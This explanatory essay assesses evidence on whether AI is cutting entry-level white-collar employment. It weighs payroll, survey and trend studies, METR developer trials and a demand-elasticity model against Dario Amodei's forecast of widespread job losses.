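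Unemployment is low, but the market is weak for people looking for work. *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Unemployment could fall anyway because the labour force had shrunk by about a million people in a year. *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that economists attribute much of the shrinkage to retirements and tighter immigration, and that some think the country now needs almost no new jobs to keep the unemployment rate steady.

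The unemployment rate also leaves out people who want a job but have stopped looking. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* puts the number of people outside the labour force who want a job at 5.5 million, compared with 6.9 million officially unemployed. Including both groups, the rate would be about 7 percent, still well below 10. The number outside the labour force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November, so discouraged graduates do not seem to be adding to it.

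Amodei's lower figure of 10 percent would mean about 17 million unemployed people in a labour force of 170.5 million, or 10 million more than now. To get there by May 2030, unemployment would have to rise by roughly 240,000 people a month. That is possible, since unemployment rose faster in the recession of 2008 and 2009, but that rise lasted about two years and this one would have to last three and a half.

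The two halves of the forecast are also hard to reconcile. If the extra 10 million unemployed people all came from losing half of the entry-level white-collar jobs, there would have to be 20 million such jobs now, and nobody who lost one could find other work. That is conceivable if "white-collar" covers every manager, professional and clerk in the country. On narrower definitions, unemployment could reach 10 percent only if the losses spread well beyond entry-level office work.

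### Payroll records of workers aged 22 to 25

Since so few people are losing jobs, researchers have to look for AI's effects in smaller groups. The best-known attempt is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees.

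They sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure, using estimates of how far a language model could speed up each occupation's tasks. They then compare employment in June 2026 with November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed group therefore stands at

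0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

of the level it would have reached had it kept pace, a gap of 19 percent. Only about half of this is an actual fall in employment. The rest is growth that exposed occupations missed.

Older workers show no comparable gap. There is also no sign of widespread job loss, since employment across all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring. The rate at which they left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. This resembles the first steps in the sequence that *Behind the Curtain* described, without the last one.

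One finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues points to AI in particular. It draws on Anthropic's data on whether people use Claude to do a task for them (automation) or to help them do it (augmentation). Occupations with more automation lost young workers, by about 10 percent for each standard deviation of automation. Augmentation had no clear effect on young workers and went with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. A possible reason is that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than judgement gained over years of practice.

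The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent eleven months later. If it keeps widening by 4 points every eleven months, it will reach about 36 percent in May 2030. If it keeps growing by the same factor, 19/15, it will reach about 52 percent. Both projections rest on only two data points, and only the second reaches Amodei's "half". Even that result would describe only young workers in exposed occupations, measured against their peers, and some of their shortfall may have nothing to do with AI.

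### Other explanations for the gap

Several other things changed for young office workers around the time ChatGPT appeared. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which made expansion more expensive. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Employers who had learned to manage remote staff could also look for cheaper workers abroad.

A tax change made developers more expensive too. From 2022, US companies had to spread the deduction for software development over five years. Suppose a start-up earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers in the United States. It made no profit, but it could deduct only a tenth of the salaries in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000, or $189,000 at the 21 percent rate.

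Brynjolfsson and colleagues test these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for other differences between them. The table gives the difference in employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds, in percentage points. The first column covers firms they could follow from 2018, and the second covers those they could follow from 2021.

| Adjustment | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
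|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, though the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects their effect on industries that make goods. The tax rule and the technology slump do not explain much either, since the gap remains when the economists leave out technology firms or computer occupations. The gap has also widened since Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

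Pandemic hiring explains part of the decline from the peak. Compared with 2018 and 2019, employment of young workers in exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020, and it has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 left relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, which a return to normal hiring would not explain.

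Offshoring is harder to rule out. The gap also appears in occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, which are difficult to move abroad. But some of these occupations were shrinking long before ChatGPT. A study by Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. The Stanford group could not reproduce this result with payroll data, and neither dataset is clearly better for answering the question.

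Of the three adjustments, the one for education reduces the difference most. It halves the difference in one sample and cuts it by more than two thirds in the other, and with all three adjustments neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. How much this matters depends on why education is related to the decline, which can't be determined from the data. If graduates are struggling because school closures left them less prepared, the adjustment rightly removes something that isn't AI. If they are struggling because AI is good at what colleges teach, the adjustment removes the effect the study is meant to measure.

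The size of the gap outside ADP's clients is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey whose confidence interval included zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Earlier versions of the paper also emphasized estimates that adjusted for shocks to each firm, which put the decline at 13 and then 16 percent. Those estimates were more sensitive to changes in the data than the simple comparison, which is now the source of the headline figure.

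The timing is also puzzling, because the decline began in 2023, when the best models could manage only programming tasks of a few minutes. Managers may have cut junior hiring because of what they expected AI to do. If so, the early part of the gap reflects their expectations more than AI's abilities.

On balance, job prospects have worsened for young people entering AI-exposed occupations at many large American employers, and AI is a plausible partial cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have isolated AI's effect.

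### Occupational change and the Danish records

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, studies whether Americans have been moving between occupations unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. It measures this with a dissimilarity index, the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. If an economy goes from half clerks and half nurses to 45 percent clerks and 55 percent nurses, the index is 5 percent. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the mix was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but that the difference began before AI was in wide use. An update in June 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

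This result is compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them are in the exposed occupations. A 19 percent shortfall in that group would equal about 1 percent of all workers and, spread over dozens of occupations, would move Yale's index by a point at most. The index also does not distinguish a 23-year-old accountant from a 50-year-old one. The blogger Dave Friedman argues that the usual statistics cannot detect what AI is changing about work. He has a point about changes within occupations, but the index would detect the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs. Because it measures the total amount of change, whatever the cause, it is little help in choosing between rival explanations.

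In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and customer-support staff. They linked the answers to government records of each person's pay and hours, then compared people who had taken up chatbots with people who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their working time, but the records showed no effect on earnings or hours. The estimates ruled out an average effect larger than 1 percent.

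Comparing people in similar jobs has an advantage over the American studies, because a rise in interest rates or a slump in one industry should affect both groups and so not distort the comparison. But if employers responded to AI by hiring fewer juniors of every kind, the comparison could miss the effect, because users and non-users would suffer alike and people who never got hired would not be included. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could do much. They are good evidence that widespread chatbot use did not quickly change the pay or hours of people already in work, but weak evidence about graduates in 2026.

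### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The largest figure in the debate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. They found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 path (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers are failing to hire people rather than laying them off, which agrees with the payroll study.

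The fall of 700,000 was counted, whereas the 1.5 million shortfall comes from extending a trend line about seven years past its last data point. If the true trend rose by 100,000 fewer jobs a year than the line does, the shortfall would shrink by about 700,000, or nearly half. The estimate also depends on the year the line starts. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that core white-collar sectors added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019. That was a long recovery, so a line fitted only to those years would be steeper than one that includes the financial crisis, and the shortfall would look larger.

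Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecasts of technology costs gives a rough idea of how far such a line can miss by chance. With 14 yearly changes on record and a forecast of seven years, the expected squared error is

(13/11) × (7 + 49/14) = 12.4,

measured in units of the squared yearly variation. Its square root is about 3.5. If white-collar employment growth typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from year to year, an ordinary miss is about 5 percent. The reported shortfall is 4.5 percent of the projected level. A gap of that size could have opened without any new cause, just as a forecast of solar prices can miss without anyone having discovered a new physical limit.

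Chance alone explains less well why these sectors kept producing more with fewer workers. According to Axios, their output grew while their employment fell by 1.9 percent from its November 2022 peak, and private employment elsewhere rose by 4.1 percent. Something made office work more productive. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) lists corrections to pandemic hiring, streamlining, and automation, including AI. The November report also cautions that interest rates and the end of the hiring boom may have contributed. A single national total is not enough to separate the effects of these causes, the tax rule and offshoring.

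Economists who follow the same data have been cautious about how much to attribute to AI. Guy Berger of the Burning Glass Institute told S&P Global (2025) that there was some evidence AI was affecting entry-level work, but that it was unclear how much it mattered compared with the business cycle. Researchers at the Canadian bank RBC found the sharpest departures from earlier trends in finance, insurance and information services, where people expect the most from AI. They thought it was too early to call this a lasting break, because productivity growth across the economy was far below the 3 percent a year that computers and the internet once brought.

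The report's evidence on beginners is also modest next to Amodei's forecast. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its average for 2021 to 2026, and in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are among the partners of RAISE US, which started with more than $500 million. The source of the funding is no reason to doubt a count of jobs, but it is a reason to look closely at the choice of baseline.

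### Software developers

If AI is displacing junior office workers anywhere, it should be doing so in software, where the tools are best and people have adopted them fastest. Yet METR's first trial of AI coding tools found that they slowed experienced developers down.

METR ran its trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Most chose Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

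The developers' misjudgement of their own speed may be a more lasting finding than the slowdown, because employers and surveys rely heavily on workers' own estimates. The study found the slowdown among experts working on familiar code, who have the least to gain from a tool that starts with no information about the project. A newcomer might well have been faster with the same tools. The study also used models that people have long since replaced.

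METR's follow-up, which began later in 2025, ran into trouble because the tools had improved. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even at $50 an hour, and between 30 and 50 percent of them said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them by hand. If a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25 percent. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that suit AI, only one of the remaining six benefits, and the measured saving drops to about 8 percent. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

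The follow-up's estimated time savings, 18 percent for returning developers and 4 percent for new ones, are therefore probably too low. Nobody knows by how much, and a larger sample would not fix this.

The program rewrites of 2026 are at the other extreme. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervising Claude finished the job in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer led most of the work with a team's support, and that the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

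Rewriting an existing program suits AI unusually well. The old program already defines what the new one should do, so few people have to agree on what the customer wants, and thousands of automatic tests can check the result. The rewrites are therefore poor evidence about ordinary development, just as METR's first trial is poor evidence about current tools. They also don't show that anyone lost work. Most companies would never have paid a team for a year or more to do a rewrite, so AI did some work that nobody would have been hired to do.

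The first version of the Stanford study found that by July 2025 the number of employed developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its late-2022 peak, while the number of older developers kept growing. The Federal Reserve study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that the occupation as a whole was still growing, though more slowly than it would have without AI.

Figures from single industries can look much more dramatic. ABC 17 News carried an analysis of more than 120,000 employees in all roles at large public technology companies, in which the share aged 21 to 25 fell from 15.0 percent in January 2023 to 6.8 percent in July 2025. This could have happened without any dismissals, because about half of the people in a five-year age band grow too old for it in two and a half years. If these companies had stopped recruiting young people and kept everyone else, the share would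 have fallen to about 7.5 percent. Many of them had already frozen hiring because of the technology slump, before AI could do much of the work.

### Output per worker and the number of jobs

A developer who produces more may be one of many or one of few, depending on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is 1.5, a price cut of 1 percent raises sales by about 1.5 percent. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor g, wages are the only cost, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. The price then falls to 1/g of its old level, sales rise by a factor of g^ε, and the number of workers changes by

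g^ε / g = g^(ε − 1).

| Output per worker | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | 9% fewer jobs | No change | 10% more jobs |
| Twice as high | 29% fewer | No change | 41% more |
| Ten times as high | 68% fewer | No change | About three times as many |

The last row is Amodei's example from May 2026, in which AI does 90 percent of the job. The same gain in productivity can eliminate two thirds of the jobs in an occupation or triple their number, so measuring productivity alone cannot show whether he or the optimists are right.

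The table overstates employment because it treats wages as the only cost, which they never are. If wages are half of the total and output per worker doubles, the cost per unit falls by only a quarter. With ε at 1.5, sales then rise by about 54 percent, but each worker produces twice as much, so employment falls by 23 percent. The same ε would be high enough to save the jobs if wages were the only cost.

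Employment also depends on how quickly demand grows compared with productivity. If output per worker doubles at once while demand grows by 15 percent a year, employment takes about five years to recover. Amodei's two positions are compatible on this view, because customers may eventually want enough extra work to employ everyone, but not soon enough to help people who graduate in the meantime.

Beginners bear most of such an adjustment even when it is small. If a firm has 1,000 employees and 100 leave each year, it has to hire 100 to stay the same size. If AI lets it manage with 5 percent fewer employees, it hires 50. Nobody loses a job and the unemployment rate may not move, but half of the openings have disappeared, and if the firm mostly recruits graduates, nearly all of that loss falls on them. Hiring rises just as sharply when demand recovers, since the same firm has to hire 150 if it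 wants 5 percent more people. A mild and temporary change could therefore halve entry-level hiring, but hiring would have to stay that low for many years to halve the number of entry-level jobs.

AI's effect on entry-level employment may become harder to identify over the next two years. Hindustan Times reports that economists expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December 2026 and again in January, and higher rates could slow hiring in 2027 for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers will then need to check whether employment in occupations exposed to AI falls behind employment in other occupations within the same firms and age groups, and whether output in the exposed occupations keeps rising while employment falls.
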